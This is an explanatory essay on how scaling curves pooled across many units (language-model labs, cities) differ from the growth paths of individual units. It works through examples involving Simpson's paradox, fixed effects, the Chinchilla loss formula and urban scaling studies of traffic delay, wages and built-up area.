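# Pooled scaling fits and the trajectories of single units, from cities to AI models

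## What a pooled fit measures and why a single unit may not follow it

A pooled scaling fit is a single curve that relates size to some outcome across many separate things. Geographers fit such curves to cities, with population on the horizontal axis and, say, hours of traffic delay on the vertical. Biologists fit them to species, and AI researchers fit them to language models, where the horizontal axis is usually the amount of computation used in training. Each separate thing, whether a city, an animal or a lab, is a unit. A unit's trajectory is the path it follows as it grows.

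People often want the trajectory of a single unit but have only pooled data. Researchers can measure a few hundred cities in one year, while waiting for one city to double takes decades. Forecasters therefore use the curve fitted across units to predict what will happen if one city doubles or one lab spends ten times as much on computation. This works when units differ from each other in the same way that each of them changes over time. That condition often fails, but the curve can still fit the data very closely.

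A cross-sectional fit compares different units at one date, and a longitudinal fit follows one unit over time. Many published fits combine the two by including several units and several years in one regression, which finds the line with the smallest squared errors.

Most scaling curves are power laws, y = a·x^b, where x is size, y is the outcome, a sets the general level, and b is the scaling exponent. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^b, which is 2 when b = 1 and about 1.41 when b = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + b·log x, a straight line with slope b, so researchers plot these relationships on logarithmic axes and use "exponent" and "slope" interchangeably. For language models the exponents are small and negative. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls with its number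 of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) with an exponent of about −0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95.

### The pooled slope is an average of two others

Three imaginary labs have each trained three models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a log10 of 22 means 10^22 operations. Only compute is on a logarithmic scale, because benchmark scores already come in points. Every lab gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in its own compute. The labs score differently at equal compute, and the table gives two versions of that difference.

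| Lab | log10 of training compute | Scores if each richer lab leads by 5 points at equal compute | Scores if each richer lab trails by 25 points at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 22, 23, 24 | 20, 30, 40 | 60, 70, 80 |
| Middle | 23, 24, 25 | 35, 45, 55 | 45, 55, 65 |
| Richest | 24, 25, 26 | 50, 60, 70 | 30, 40, 50 |

The within-unit slope is 10 in both versions. The between-unit slope comes from comparing the labs' averages. In the version where richer labs lead, average scores are 30, 45 and 60 at average compute of 23, 24 and 25, so the between-unit slope is 15. A line fitted to all nine models in that version has a slope of 12.5.

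The halfway result is no accident. Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2018), in *Fixed and random effects models*, give the general formula:

pooled slope = (1 − ρ) × within-unit slope + ρ × between-unit slope

where ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in x that lies between units. For the three labs, measure variation as squared distance. Each lab's models sit at −1, 0 and +1 from that lab's average compute, which makes 2 per lab and 6 in all. The lab averages sit at −1, 0 and +1 from the overall average of 24, and each counts three times because it stands for three models, which again makes 6. So ρ is one half, and the pooled slope is (10 + 15)/2 = 12.5.

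If richer labs trail by 25 points, the lab averages are 70, 55 and 40, and the between-lab slope is −15. The pooled slope is then (10 − 15)/2 = −2.5, so the line through all the models slopes down even though every lab improves with compute.

A careful reader would be suspicious of the downward line but not of the line with slope 12.5, because it accounts for 96 percent of the variance in the scores. Yet that line predicts that the poorest lab would gain 25 points from a hundredfold increase in compute, when the lab would actually gain 20.

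The weights come from the design of the dataset, not from how labs work. Suppose each lab had published three models a tenth of a step apart on the log scale. Nearly all the variation in compute would then lie between labs, and the pooled slope would be 14.95. If each lab's models had been two steps apart, it would be 11. Hait (2026), in *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation*, adds that small groups give the between-unit slope more weight, because chance variation in their averages counts as variation between units. With ten observations per group, if 5 percent of the true variation lies between groups, the between-group slope gets a weight of 14.5 percent. A single pooled slope must lie between its within-unit and between-unit components. The product of two pooled slopes, which a forecaster might use to go from one quantity to a second and then to a third, can fall outside the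 corresponding range.

### How units differ, and what happens if one grows

Each of these slopes is arithmetically correct. The between-lab slope of 15 is how much higher we should expect one lab's scores to be than another's if it uses ten times the compute. The within-lab slope of 10 is how much we should expect a lab's scores to rise when it increases its own compute tenfold. The pooled slope is useful when we know only a model's compute, because it gives the best straight-line guess at the model's score, provided the model comes from the same mix of labs and sizes as the data.

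The answers can point in opposite directions in real data too. Richer American states tend to elect Democrats, but within a state richer voters tend to support Republicans, an example Bell and colleagues take from the statistician Andrew Gelman. They also cite research showing that Europeans ask their governments for more redistribution when inequality is higher than usual in their country, although people in countries that are always more unequal do not generally ask for more.

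When the two slopes agree, a pooled estimate is more precise than an estimate of either slope alone because it draws on both kinds of variation. Bell and colleagues recommend separating the slopes as a starting point, but accept that a slight bias may be worth the extra precision for some purposes. Whether the slopes agree still needs to be tested, which requires repeated observations of the same units.

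### Where the gap comes from

The regression leaves out the labs' lead or lag at equal compute, which affects the score and is correlated with compute. The resulting error is the product of this omitted variable's effect on the outcome at equal x and the amount the variable rises when x rises by one (Strezhnev 2026, *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*).

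In the three-lab example, number the labs 0, 1 and 2 from poorest to richest. Across the nine models, this number rises by ½ for each tenfold increase in compute. If each step up in lab number raises the score by 5 points at a given compute, the error is 5 × ½ = 2.5 and the pooled slope is 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. If each step lowers the score by 25 points, the error is −12.5 and the pooled slope is −2.5. The error is zero if lab number is uncorrelated with compute or has no effect on the score at a given compute. So labs can differ greatly in skill without distorting the pooled slope, as long as skill is uncorrelated with compute.

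The formula also lets a researcher calculate how large an unobserved difference would have to be to account for a pooled result. In 1959, statisticians took this approach to smoking and lung cancer, asking how closely a hidden trait would need to track both before it could account for the whole link. The same calculation works for any pooled slope. For AI models, a researcher can work out how much better the big labs would have to be, at equal compute, for the true gain from compute to be half the apparent gain.

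Besides having levels that vary with size, units may also have different slopes. If the three labs gained 5, 10 and 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the common within-lab slope would still be 10, which would match only one of the three labs.

A general rise over time biases the slope within each unit as well as the slope across units. Suppose each lab trains one model a year, with ten times the compute of its last, while better published methods add 4 points a year to every lab's scores. Each lab's scores then rise 14 points per tenfold increase in compute, but compute accounts for only 10 of those points. Following a single unit does not separate the two effects, because its size increases in step with time.

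Selection bias arises when a unit's size depends on an unmeasured quality that also affects the outcome, for example when a lab gives large budgets only to methods that did well in small trials. When trajectories are curved, their average can also have a shape that none of them has.

### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

Two well-known statistical errors are close relatives of the falling line through three improving labs, and people often mix them up.

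In Simpson's paradox, an association in a whole population disappears, appears or reverses when the population is split into subgroups. Karl Pearson described it in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, but it is named after Edward Simpson. *Simpson's Paradox* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) opens with an example from his 1951 paper, in which 20 of 40 treated patients and 6 of 12 untreated patients recover, so the treatment looks useless. Yet treated patients recover more often within each sex. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients recover (62 percent) against 4 of 7 untreated (57 percent), and among women, 12 of 27 (44 percent) against 2 of 5 (40 percent).

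Men recover more often than women with or without the treatment, but they make up a third of the treated group and more than half of the untreated group. Each group's overall rate is an average of the men's and women's rates, weighted by their shares of the group. If the share of men were the same in both groups, the reversal could not happen, which is why random assignment prevents it in large trials. The same reversal appeared in early Covid-19 data. The share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but within every age group it was higher in China.

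Full reversals may be rare. According to the encyclopedia, the probability of a reversal was below 3 percent in simulations with randomly generated tables, but it is unclear how much that means for real data, which researchers can split in many ways. A pooled fit can mislead without any reversal. The pooled slope of 12.5 has the right sign but is steeper than the slope in every lab.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that an association among group averages also holds among the members of the groups. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the standard example, using data from the 1930 United States census on 97 million people aged ten and over. About 9.9 percent of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1 percent of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive for individuals, at 0.118.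 But the correlation between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.526 across the 48 states, and −0.619 across the nine divisions into which the Census Bureau grouped them.

Correlations among areas and among individuals can differ widely even when they have the same sign. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 among states and 0.946 among divisions. From an area's percentages, we can work out how many residents are foreign-born and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both, so very different populations can produce the same state-level figures. Robinson concluded that correlations among areas cannot substitute for correlations among people.

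Epidemiologists have since worried about applying that lesson too broadly. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the belief that associations among individuals are inherently closer to causation than associations among groups. The example of the three labs partly supports this criticism, because a general rise over time can distort the within-lab slope too.

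In the example where labs with more compute do worse, the two errors differ in what data the analyst has. An analyst who has only the three lab averages and concludes from their slope of −15 that more compute would hurt any given lab has committed the ecological fallacy, and cannot detect the error from those averages. An analyst who has all nine models and fits a single line with a slope of −2.5 has run into Simpson's paradox, and can find the mistake by labelling the points by lab.

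### Fixed effects and random slopes

The usual remedy is to give each unit its own constant, called a fixed effect. The economist Yair Mundlak did this for farms in 1961, giving each farmer a separate constant to keep differences in management out of the estimates. Subtracting each unit's average from its x and y values and fitting one line to what remains gives the same slope. For the three labs, that slope is 10 in both versions of the example. The analyst does not need to know or measure what makes some labs do better.

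Fixed effects remove whatever stays constant within a unit, and less stays constant as the record gets longer. Millimet and Bellemare (2023), in *Fixed Effects and Causal Inference*, point out that Mundlak knew this, since he assumed that management holds steady for "a few years", but that later users forgot it. Over decades, a country's institutions change, and so do a worker's skills and motivation. When Millimet and Bellemare reran published studies with methods that rely on shorter periods, such as comparing each observation only with the one before it, they reached qualitatively different conclusions. There is the same reason to doubt that a lab's fixed effect stays constant, given how quickly staff and methods change.

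Fixed effects also assume that units would otherwise move in parallel. Rüttenauer and Ludwig (2020), in *Fixed Effects Individual Slopes*, illustrate the problem with marriage and wages. Studies with fixed effects had found that men earn more after they marry, but men whose wages were already rising faster were more likely to marry and would have earned more anyway. A constant for each man removes his higher starting wage from the estimate but not his faster wage growth. When the model also gives each man his own wage trend, the evidence for a causal effect of marriage disappears. The same bias would arise if a lab was improving quickly for other reasons and attracted more compute because of it. Adding a trend for each unit requires at least three observations per unit.

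Random slopes are a compromise between one slope for all units and a separate estimate for each. Each unit has its own slope, but the analyst treats the slopes as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates that distribution's average and spread. Units with few or noisy observations get estimates closer to the average. Bell and colleagues show how much random slopes can matter by reanalysing two studies of countries. The first had found that democracy lowers tariffs. With random slopes, the estimated effect shrank from −0.227 to −0.143 and its standard error rose from 0.086 to 0.187, which left no clear effect. The original result was due to a single country, Bangladesh. The second study had linked public debt to slower growth. Its estimate stayed at −0.021, but the standard error tripled.

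Random slopes still assume that the units are similar enough for one to carry information about another, and that their slopes are unrelated to their sizes. They also assume a normal distribution, but this seems to matter least, since violating it did only modest harm in simulations by Bell and colleagues. Neither method deals with an unmeasured influence that changes over time along with x.

### The basic scaling law for language models

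AI researchers fit a formula with two kinds of size in it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 percent. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

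During training, processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

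Their published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. The original constants imply that the best use of compute is about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla had.

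With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.97, the sum of E (1.82) and two terms of about 0.08 each, all rounded here. Doubling the parameters would cut the first 0.08 term by 21 percent and leave E unchanged. On logarithmic axes, the total loss therefore flattens toward E, and a plain power law, which is a straight line on those axes, can only approximate it over a limited range.

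Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found the additive form accurate for runs with ordinary proportions of data to parameters but wrong by up to several percent at the extremes. They raised the sum of the two size terms to an additional exponent, so that the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. On their own set of runs, this cut the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2 to 0.7 percent.

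Still, the data behind these formulas have an advantage over data on cities. Hoffmann and colleagues chose N and D themselves for more than 400 runs, so hidden differences in quality were unlikely to correlate with compute. Data on models that different companies chose to train and publish lack this safeguard.

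## Cities: traffic delay, wages and built-up area

Nobody assigns populations to cities the way Hoffmann and colleagues assigned parameters and tokens to their training runs. Large cities also differ from small ones in age, industry and government, any of which may affect wages or traffic. But cities have long records, so researchers can compare the curve across many cities with the path each one took.

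The study of such curves is called urban scaling. An exponent above 1 means that larger cities have more of something per resident, and an exponent below 1 means that they have less. Depersin and Barthelemy (2018), in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities*, cite typical values from work by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues in 2007: 1.27 for new patents, 1.16 for serious crime, and less than 1 for petrol stations. The usual explanation is that each resident of a large city interacts with more people, which produces more inventions and crimes, and shares each road, pipe and petrol station with more people.

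*The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) states the strongest form of the idea, that the same relations between size and outcome hold in all systems of cities and over time. Taken literally, this means a city whose population doubles will come to look like a city that is twice its size today.

### Traffic delay in 101 American cities

Depersin and Barthelemy tested this with the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's estimates of the hours that drivers lose to congestion each year in 101 US cities. They measured a city's size by its number of car commuters, about 35 percent of the population, and got similar results with population itself. Across cities in 2014 alone, the exponent was 1.23. A single power law fitted to all 3,333 points from 1982 to 2014, one for each city and year, has an exponent of 1.36. If that exponent described how each city grows, a city that doubled its number of commuters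 would lose 2.57 times as many hours, or 28 percent more per commuter.

Few of the cities grew like that. Delay followed a power law in 31 of them, but the exponents averaged 2.46. Only Phoenix (1.20) and Sarasota (1.45) were below 1.5, and 13 cities were above 2.5. With an exponent of 2.46, doubling the number of commuters multiplies total delay by 5.5 and delay per commuter by 2.75.

The pooled exponent is much lower because most of the variation in size is between cities. Their populations range from about 100,000 to around 10 million, while the number of commuters in any one city grew by a factor of only 1.2 to 6 over the whole period. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slopes between and within cities, and the slope between cities gets nearly all the weight.

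About 40 percent of the 101 cities changed slope, usually abruptly. Their exponents averaged 5.35 before the change and 1.32 after it. The later average is close to the pooled value, but the individual exponents after the change ranged from −0.11 in Winston-Salem to 4.73 in Jackson. In Birmingham, Alabama, the exponent fell from 5.7 to about 1 in 1998, when the distance driven per commuter stopped rising and began to decline slowly. The remaining 30 percent or so of the cities had no common pattern.

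These city exponents are imprecise. In a city where the number of commuters rose by only a fifth in three decades, a few bad counts can change the fitted slope a lot, and Depersin and Barthelemy say that accurate values would require much more data. But random errors in counting commuters tend to flatten the slope, so they do not easily explain why 29 of the 31 exponents exceed 1.5.

### Path dependence

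An outcome is path-dependent if what happens next in a city depends on how it reached its present state as well as on the state itself. Depersin and Barthelemy illustrate this with Akron, Ohio, and Albuquerque, New Mexico. On a graph of delay per commuter against number of commuters, the two cities' curves cross at a point where both have the same number of commuters and the same delay. Afterwards, as the number of commuters rises, delay per commuter stays roughly constant in Akron and falls in Albuquerque. If the number of commuters and current delay determined what came next, both cities would have followed the same curve from that point.

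The crossing rules out any formula in which delay depends only on the number of commuters. It is weaker evidence that history itself matters, because Akron and Albuquerque also differ in lasting ways, such as geography, and cities can pass through the same point in different years. As an extreme example of how much the year can matter, Depersin and Barthelemy compare central Paris, which had about a million people in 1840, with Phoenix, which had about a million in 1990. Hardly anyone would expect the two to have developed alike from there.

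The abrupt changes in slope occurred at dates scattered over the period, which makes a single national cause, such as a federal road programme, unlikely. They tended to come at similar levels of congestion, on average at 39 hours of delay per commuter a year, with a standard deviation of 18. Depersin and Barthelemy suggest that congestion itself may trigger the change, perhaps because people begin to drive less, but they leave the question open. If they are right, cities share a rule based on delay, which a curve against population would not reveal.

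Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, considers traffic a poor test of urban scaling because local transport policy and commuting habits affect delay largely independently of city size. That is a fair objection to using traffic data to measure the effect of size. Anyone using the exponent of 1.36 to forecast delay in Akron still has a problem, since policy and commuting habits there will keep changing.

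### Rebuilding the cross-sectional exponent from the cities' own slopes

Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, worked out how the exponent across cities at one date relates to the paths of those cities. Let x be the logarithm of a city's population P and y the logarithm of the outcome Y. Around any date, a short stretch of the city's path is roughly a straight line on these scales:

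y = k + b·x

The slope b is the city's own exponent at that time. Marquis and Barthelemy usually estimate it from a five-year window. The intercept k gives the level of the line. Both b and k can differ from city to city.

The least-squares slope across all cities at that date is Cov(x, y)/Var(x). Var(x), the variance, is the average squared distance of x from its mean. Cov(x, y), the covariance, is the average product of the distances of x and y from their means, and is positive if larger cities tend to have more of the outcome. Putting k + b·x in place of y splits the slope in two:

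cross-sectional exponent = Cov(x, k)/Var(x) + Cov(x, b·x)/Var(x)

Now write each city's b as the average over all cities, b̄, plus that city's deviation from it. Because b̄ is the same for every city, Cov(x, b̄·x) is b̄·Var(x), and dividing by Var(x) leaves b̄. The result is

cross-sectional exponent = b̄ + Cov(x, k)/Var(x) + Cov(x, (b − b̄)·x)/Var(x)

The first covariance term is the omitted-variable error from the three-lab example, and it is positive if larger cities have higher intercepts. The second can be nonzero only if cities have different slopes. The cross-sectional exponent equals the average city exponent when both terms are zero or when they cancel.

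Marquis and Barthelemy find that the three terms add up closely to the exponent they get by fitting the cross-section directly. This match confirms that their local fits are good, but it is not evidence for or against a theory of how cities grow, because the equation holds for any slopes as long as each city's line passes through the city's actual point.

The two covariance terms are also hard to interpret separately when slopes differ. The intercept k is the value of the line at x = 0, a city with one inhabitant, where a steep line through a real city has a very low value. Counting population in millions instead of persons moves x = 0 to a city of a million people, which changes each covariance term but not their sum. The sum matters because it is the gap between the exponent across cities and the average exponent within them.

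### Wages

For wages, the gap between the pooled exponent and the average exponent within cities is very wide. Across 363 metropolitan areas in the United States in 2006, total wages scaled as population to the power 1.13, close to the 7/6 (about 1.17) that one theory of urban interaction predicts. The pooled exponent hardly changed between 1969 and 2015. Over the same years, according to Marquis and Barthelemy, the average exponent within cities was typically between 4 and 5, so the covariance terms must add up to roughly −3 to −4.

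An exponent of 4 would mean that total wages grow 16-fold when population doubles, and an exponent of 5 would mean 32-fold. City size alone could not plausibly cause increases that large. Over several decades pay rises in every city, including those that barely grow, and a fit of wages against population alone includes that rise in the exponent. The exponents of 4 to 5 therefore show that 1.13 does not describe how wages and population moved together in a typical city, but not that the exponent for the effect of size itself differs from 1.13.

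### Built-up area

The exponent relating built-up area to population can be below 1 across cities but above 1 within individual cities. Marquis and Barthelemy studied 19 cities with yearly data over 30 years. In most of them, area grew linearly with population, or in two linear segments with different slopes. When they fitted power laws to the individual cities anyway, the exponents averaged 1.06, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Across the same cities, the exponent was between 0.5 and 0.7.

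If an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 described how each city grows, a city whose population doubled would spread over only 41 to 62 percent more land and become denser. But an exponent in this range can arise across cities without any city changing its density. If land per resident is fixed over time in every city, but is 20 percent lower in cities that are twice as large, each city's own exponent is exactly 1, while the exponent across cities is 1 + log₂ 0.8, or 0.68. If it were 20 percent higher in cities twice as large, the exponent across cities would be 1.26.

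Exponents across cities do fall on both sides of 1. In a historical collection of cities that covers 1800 to 2000, the cross-sectional exponent is above 1, although area and population again follow nearly straight lines within the individual cities. Marquis and Barthelemy explain both results with a model in which land use changes at a threshold. Each city takes up a₁ square metres per resident until its population reaches the threshold, and a₂ square metres for each resident it adds after that. If the cities in a sample lie on both sides of their thresholds, the cross-sectional exponent is approximately

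1 + C·(ln a₂ − ln a₁)

where C is a positive number that depends on how populations and thresholds are distributed. The exponent is below 1 if newcomers use less land than earlier residents did, and above 1 if they use more.

Three imaginary cities, with populations of 100,000, 400,000 and 1.6 million, show the effect. Up to a threshold of 400,000 people, each resident takes up 200 square metres, so the two smaller cities cover 20 and 80 square kilometres. If each resident beyond the threshold takes up 100 square metres, the largest city covers 200 square kilometres and the exponent across the three cities is 0.83. If each takes up 400 square metres instead, the largest city covers 560 square kilometres and the exponent is 1.20.

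The example also shows a limit of the model, because area that grows linearly with population need not grow in proportion to it. When the middle city grows to 1.6 million on 100 square metres per newcomer, its population quadruples but its area grows only 2.5-fold. Its own exponent over that growth is 0.66, so it becomes denser. The approximate formula treats every city's exponent as 1, which is accurate only well below or well above the threshold. Because these three cities share one threshold, comparing them is a good guide to how the smaller ones grow, but if thresholds varied between cities, the comparison would not be a guide to any particular city. The measurements on the 19 real cities are therefore stronger evidence than the model, though 19 is a small sample.

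In larger samples, the growth paths of individual cities vary more than straight-line growth suggests. *As Cities Grow, They Spread Out Rather Than Rise* (Zhang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tracked the area of residential buildings in 589 cities whose populations grew continuously from 1975 to 2025. The exponent was below 1 in 50.6 percent of the cities, indistinguishable from 1 in 26.0 percent and above 1 in 23.4 percent. Initially dense cities tended to thin out as they grew, while sparse ones filled in, so densities converged on roughly 0.01 to 0.1 residents per square metre of residential area. This convergence is a mild form of path dependence, in which the influence of the past fades over time.

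*Universal Patterns in the Long-term Growth of Urban Infrastructure in U.S. Cities* (2024) finds that larger cities tended to have smaller exponents between 1900 and 2015, and that neighbouring cities had similar exponents. It also describes formerly dense populations spreading rapidly into undeveloped land. A city's own exponent can thus vary systematically with its size and region, and an average over all cities hides this variation too.

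*Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) makes the same comparison for several outcomes in 275 Chinese cities between 2000 and 2016, and repeats it with the American traffic data. In the table, the first column of figures gives the average of the exponents fitted across cities in each year, and the second gives the average of the exponents within cities.

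| Outcome | Exponent across cities | Average exponent within cities |
|---|---|---|
| Built-up area, China | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Road length, China | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Household electricity use, China | 1.05 | 2.74 |
| Economic output (GDP), China | 1.14 | 3.18 |
| Traffic delay, United States | 1.29 | 2.41 |

The average exponent is higher within cities than across them in every row. For built-up area and road length, it is above 1 within cities but below 1 across them. Individual cities vary widely, from −6.23 to 13.53 for built-up area, and Xu and colleagues discarded the extremes before averaging. Cities' exponents also changed over time. The share of cities with an exponent above 1 for built-up area rose from 38 percent between 2000 and 2008 to 64 percent between 2008 and 2016.

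### Growth that all cities share

Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time*, defend the cross-sectional exponent. They argue that the cross-sectional exponent and the exponent over time both mix the effects of size and time, but in different proportions, and that the exponent over time is less reliable because it is sensitive to growth unrelated to population.

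Their argument rests on a short derivation, which Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2020), in *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities*, also give. Suppose that at every date all cities lie on one power law:

Y = Y₀·P^b

Here b is the cross-sectional exponent and does not change, while Y₀, the level common to all cities, rises over time. Let ln Y₀ rise by η (eta) each year and let the logarithm of one city's population rise by γ (gamma). For small changes these are simply the yearly growth rates. The logarithm of the city's outcome then rises by η + b·γ a year. The city's own exponent is this rise divided by the rise in the logarithm of its population:

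city exponent = (η + b·γ)/γ = b + η/γ

If b = 1.13 for wages and pay at any given city size rises by 3 percent a year, a city whose population grows by 3 percent a year will have an exponent of 2.13. At 1 percent population growth the exponent is 4.13, at 0.2 percent it is 16.13, and in a city that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year it is −4.87. Size has the same effect in all four cities, but the exponent becomes extreme as population growth approaches zero because wages keep rising while the population barely changes.

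This explains much of what the critics found. An ordinary combination of growth rates can produce the American wage exponents of 4 to 5. Marquis and Barthelemy note that the average exponent within cities matched the cross-sectional one only right after the 2008 financial crisis, as the formula implies for a period when wages at a given city size stopped rising.

Shared growth also fits part of the traffic data. Among the cities with a single power law, Depersin and Barthelemy found lower exponents where population had grown faster, and no relation between the exponent and the city's final size. Over 32 years, the number of commuters grew by a factor of 1.2 in the slowest-growing city, or 0.57 percent a year, and by a factor of 6 in the fastest, or 5.6 percent a year. If delay at a given size rose by 2 percent a year and the cross-sectional exponent was 1.29, the formula would give exponents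 of 4.8 for the slowest-growing city and 1.65 for the fastest. They measured exponents from 1.20 to 4.31. Shared growth cannot explain the abrupt changes in slope, because a drop in the shared growth rate would bend every city's path in the same year.

Under the formula's assumptions, neither exponent on its own gives a good forecast. Consider a city whose population has been growing by 1 percent a year, while pay in a city of fixed population rises by 3 percent a year. If these rates continue for 20 years, the city's total wages will grow by a factor of 2.28. The cross-sectional exponent of 1.13, applied to population growth alone, gives 1.25. The city's own exponent of 4.13 gives the right answer, but only while its population keeps growing at the old rate. If population growth rises to 2 percent a year, total wages will grow by a factor of 2.86, but the exponent of 4.13 predicts 5.2.

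But the derivation assumes the point in dispute. It places every city on the cross-sectional curve at every date, so a growing city must move along that curve, apart from the shared rise. Suppose larger cities have always been richer for some other reason, such as a good harbour, and the true effect of size within a city is smaller than b. The same steps then give the same formula with the smaller effect in place of b, and slow-growing cities still have enormous exponents. Steep and scattered city exponents are therefore compatible with the cross-sectional law but do not confirm it. Evidence that cities move with exponent b once the shared growth is removed could confirm it.

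### Removing the shared growth

Ribeiro and colleagues looked for that evidence in 5,507 Brazilian cities between 1998 and 2014, using GDP and the length of the water supply network. Across cities, the exponent for GDP averaged 1.04 and stayed nearly constant, while the exponent for water networks was below 1 and falling. Before any correction, the growth paths of GDP were steeper than the cross-sectional line. The researchers then divided each city's figure by the common level Y₀ for that year and refitted the city exponents.

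For GDP, the corrected exponents clustered around the cross-sectional value, as the defenders would expect. For water networks, the uncorrected exponents were closer to the cross-sectional value than the corrected ones. The correction removes a single yearly level shared by all cities, so it cannot remove growth that varies with city size. Smaller cities extended their water networks faster than larger ones, beyond what their population growth would imply. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that large cities had built their networks earlier and that small cities were catching up.

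Xu and colleagues found uneven growth of this kind in China. They define a city's extra growth as the actual increase in its built-up area minus the increase that the cross-sectional exponent would predict from its population growth. If all cities have the same extra growth, it is the η of the formula, and the curve across cities moves up without changing its slope. The cross-sectional exponent rose from 2000 to 2008, when larger cities had more extra growth, and fell from 2008 to 2016, when they had less. A stable cross-sectional exponent, such as the one for Brazilian GDP, therefore suggests that growth unrelated to population has been about equal in cities of all sizes. It does not show how strongly population affects the outcome, because permanent advantages of large cities also leave the exponent stable.

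Ribeiro and colleagues also restricted the sample to cities that grew fast, where η/γ is small. As they raised the minimum growth, the average city exponent fell toward the cross-sectional one for both GDP and water networks. But requiring population to have quadrupled left only 13 cities. Fast-growing cities may also have rising output for reasons other than their size, since a boom can draw people in. Even for GDP, where the average agrees with the cross-sectional exponent, the corrected exponents of individual cities still differ from one another.

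Keuschnigg had far more detailed data, from Swedish registers that gave the yearly wages of 1.12 million Swedish-born men in 73 labour market areas from 1990 to 2012. The outcome is the average wage per worker, so an exponent of 0 means that size makes no difference. The exponent across areas was 0.027 in 1990 and 0.039 in 2012, while the exponent within areas averaged 0.819. The number of workers in the data rose steadily in every area, which made size almost interchangeable with time.

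Keuschnigg then controlled for economic change. Adding GDP per head and education lowered the exponent within areas to 0.191. Following individual workers, and allowing for their education, experience, employment and moves between areas, lowered it to 0.094. So nearly nine-tenths of the original slope came from something other than size, much as Bettencourt and colleagues would predict. The remaining exponent was still more than twice the cross-sectional exponent of 0.039. Doubling an area's workforce raises the average wage by 6.7 percent at an exponent of 0.094 and by 2.7 percent at 0.039. (Keuschnigg gives 9.4 and 3.9 percent, which come from reading the exponents directly as percentages.) Some of the remaining gap may also be growth shared equally by all areas, because the controls do not include a separate constant for each year to absorb it.

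The third attempt, by Hong, Frank and colleagues in *The universal pathway to innovative urban economies* (2020), concerns employment in American cities. They argue that growing cities shift from manual work to services at about 1.2 million inhabitants, and that one city followed through time shows the same pattern as many cities of different sizes at one date. They score this agreement by removing nationwide growth from each city's exponent, dividing its distance from the cross-sectional exponent by the cross-sectional exponent, and subtracting the result from 1. The average score was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement.

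Marquis and Barthelemy answer that the agreement appears only after dividing by a national quantity, so it is not a property of the cities. The division is reasonable for isolating the effect of size, since wages and jobs respond to national booms unrelated to any one city's population. It is harder to justify as support for the claim that a city's history repeats the cross-section, because national growth is part of that history. The score is also less impressive than it may sound. If the cross-sectional exponent is 1.2, a city scores 0.7 with an exponent of 0.84, which means the amount per resident falls as the city grows, or with an exponent of 1.56, which means it rises steeply.

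### What the two sides still dispute

Marquis and Barthelemy accept the formula with η/γ as mathematically correct, and both sides regard the diverging exponents as artefacts. Bettencourt and colleagues therefore prefer the cross-section, which is closer to their theory and still works when population is constant. Marquis and Barthelemy attribute the artefacts to describing each city by a power law with a fixed level, so that the exponent has to account for all growth over time. They would rather change this description and keep studying each city's trajectory. They can do this for built-up area without diverging exponents, because land per resident stays constant in many cities or switches from one value to another.

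Part of this disagreement is about which quantity is fundamental, and no measurement will settle that part. Marquis and Barthelemy start from the trajectories and treat the cross-sectional exponent as a by-product, whereas Bettencourt and colleagues derive the trajectories from the cross-sectional law. Given the same size effect, shared growth and population forecast, both would calculate the same future wages for a city. In *Urban scaling theory*, Lobo, Bettencourt and Ortman (2025) write that some misunderstandings have arisen about the nature and purpose of the research, which suggests that the law's defenders also think the dispute is partly about what the exponents are for.

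The remaining empirical questions are how much an outcome changes when one city grows and everything else stays the same, and whether the cross-sectional exponent gives that number. It does on average for Brazilian GDP, but so far it does not, or not exactly, for Brazilian water networks and Swedish wages. To estimate the number without dividing by small changes in population, researchers can plot the change in the logarithm of each city's outcome against the change in the logarithm of its population and fit a line. The slope is the effect of size and the intercept is the growth shared by all cities, as long as cities did not attract people because they were already booming.

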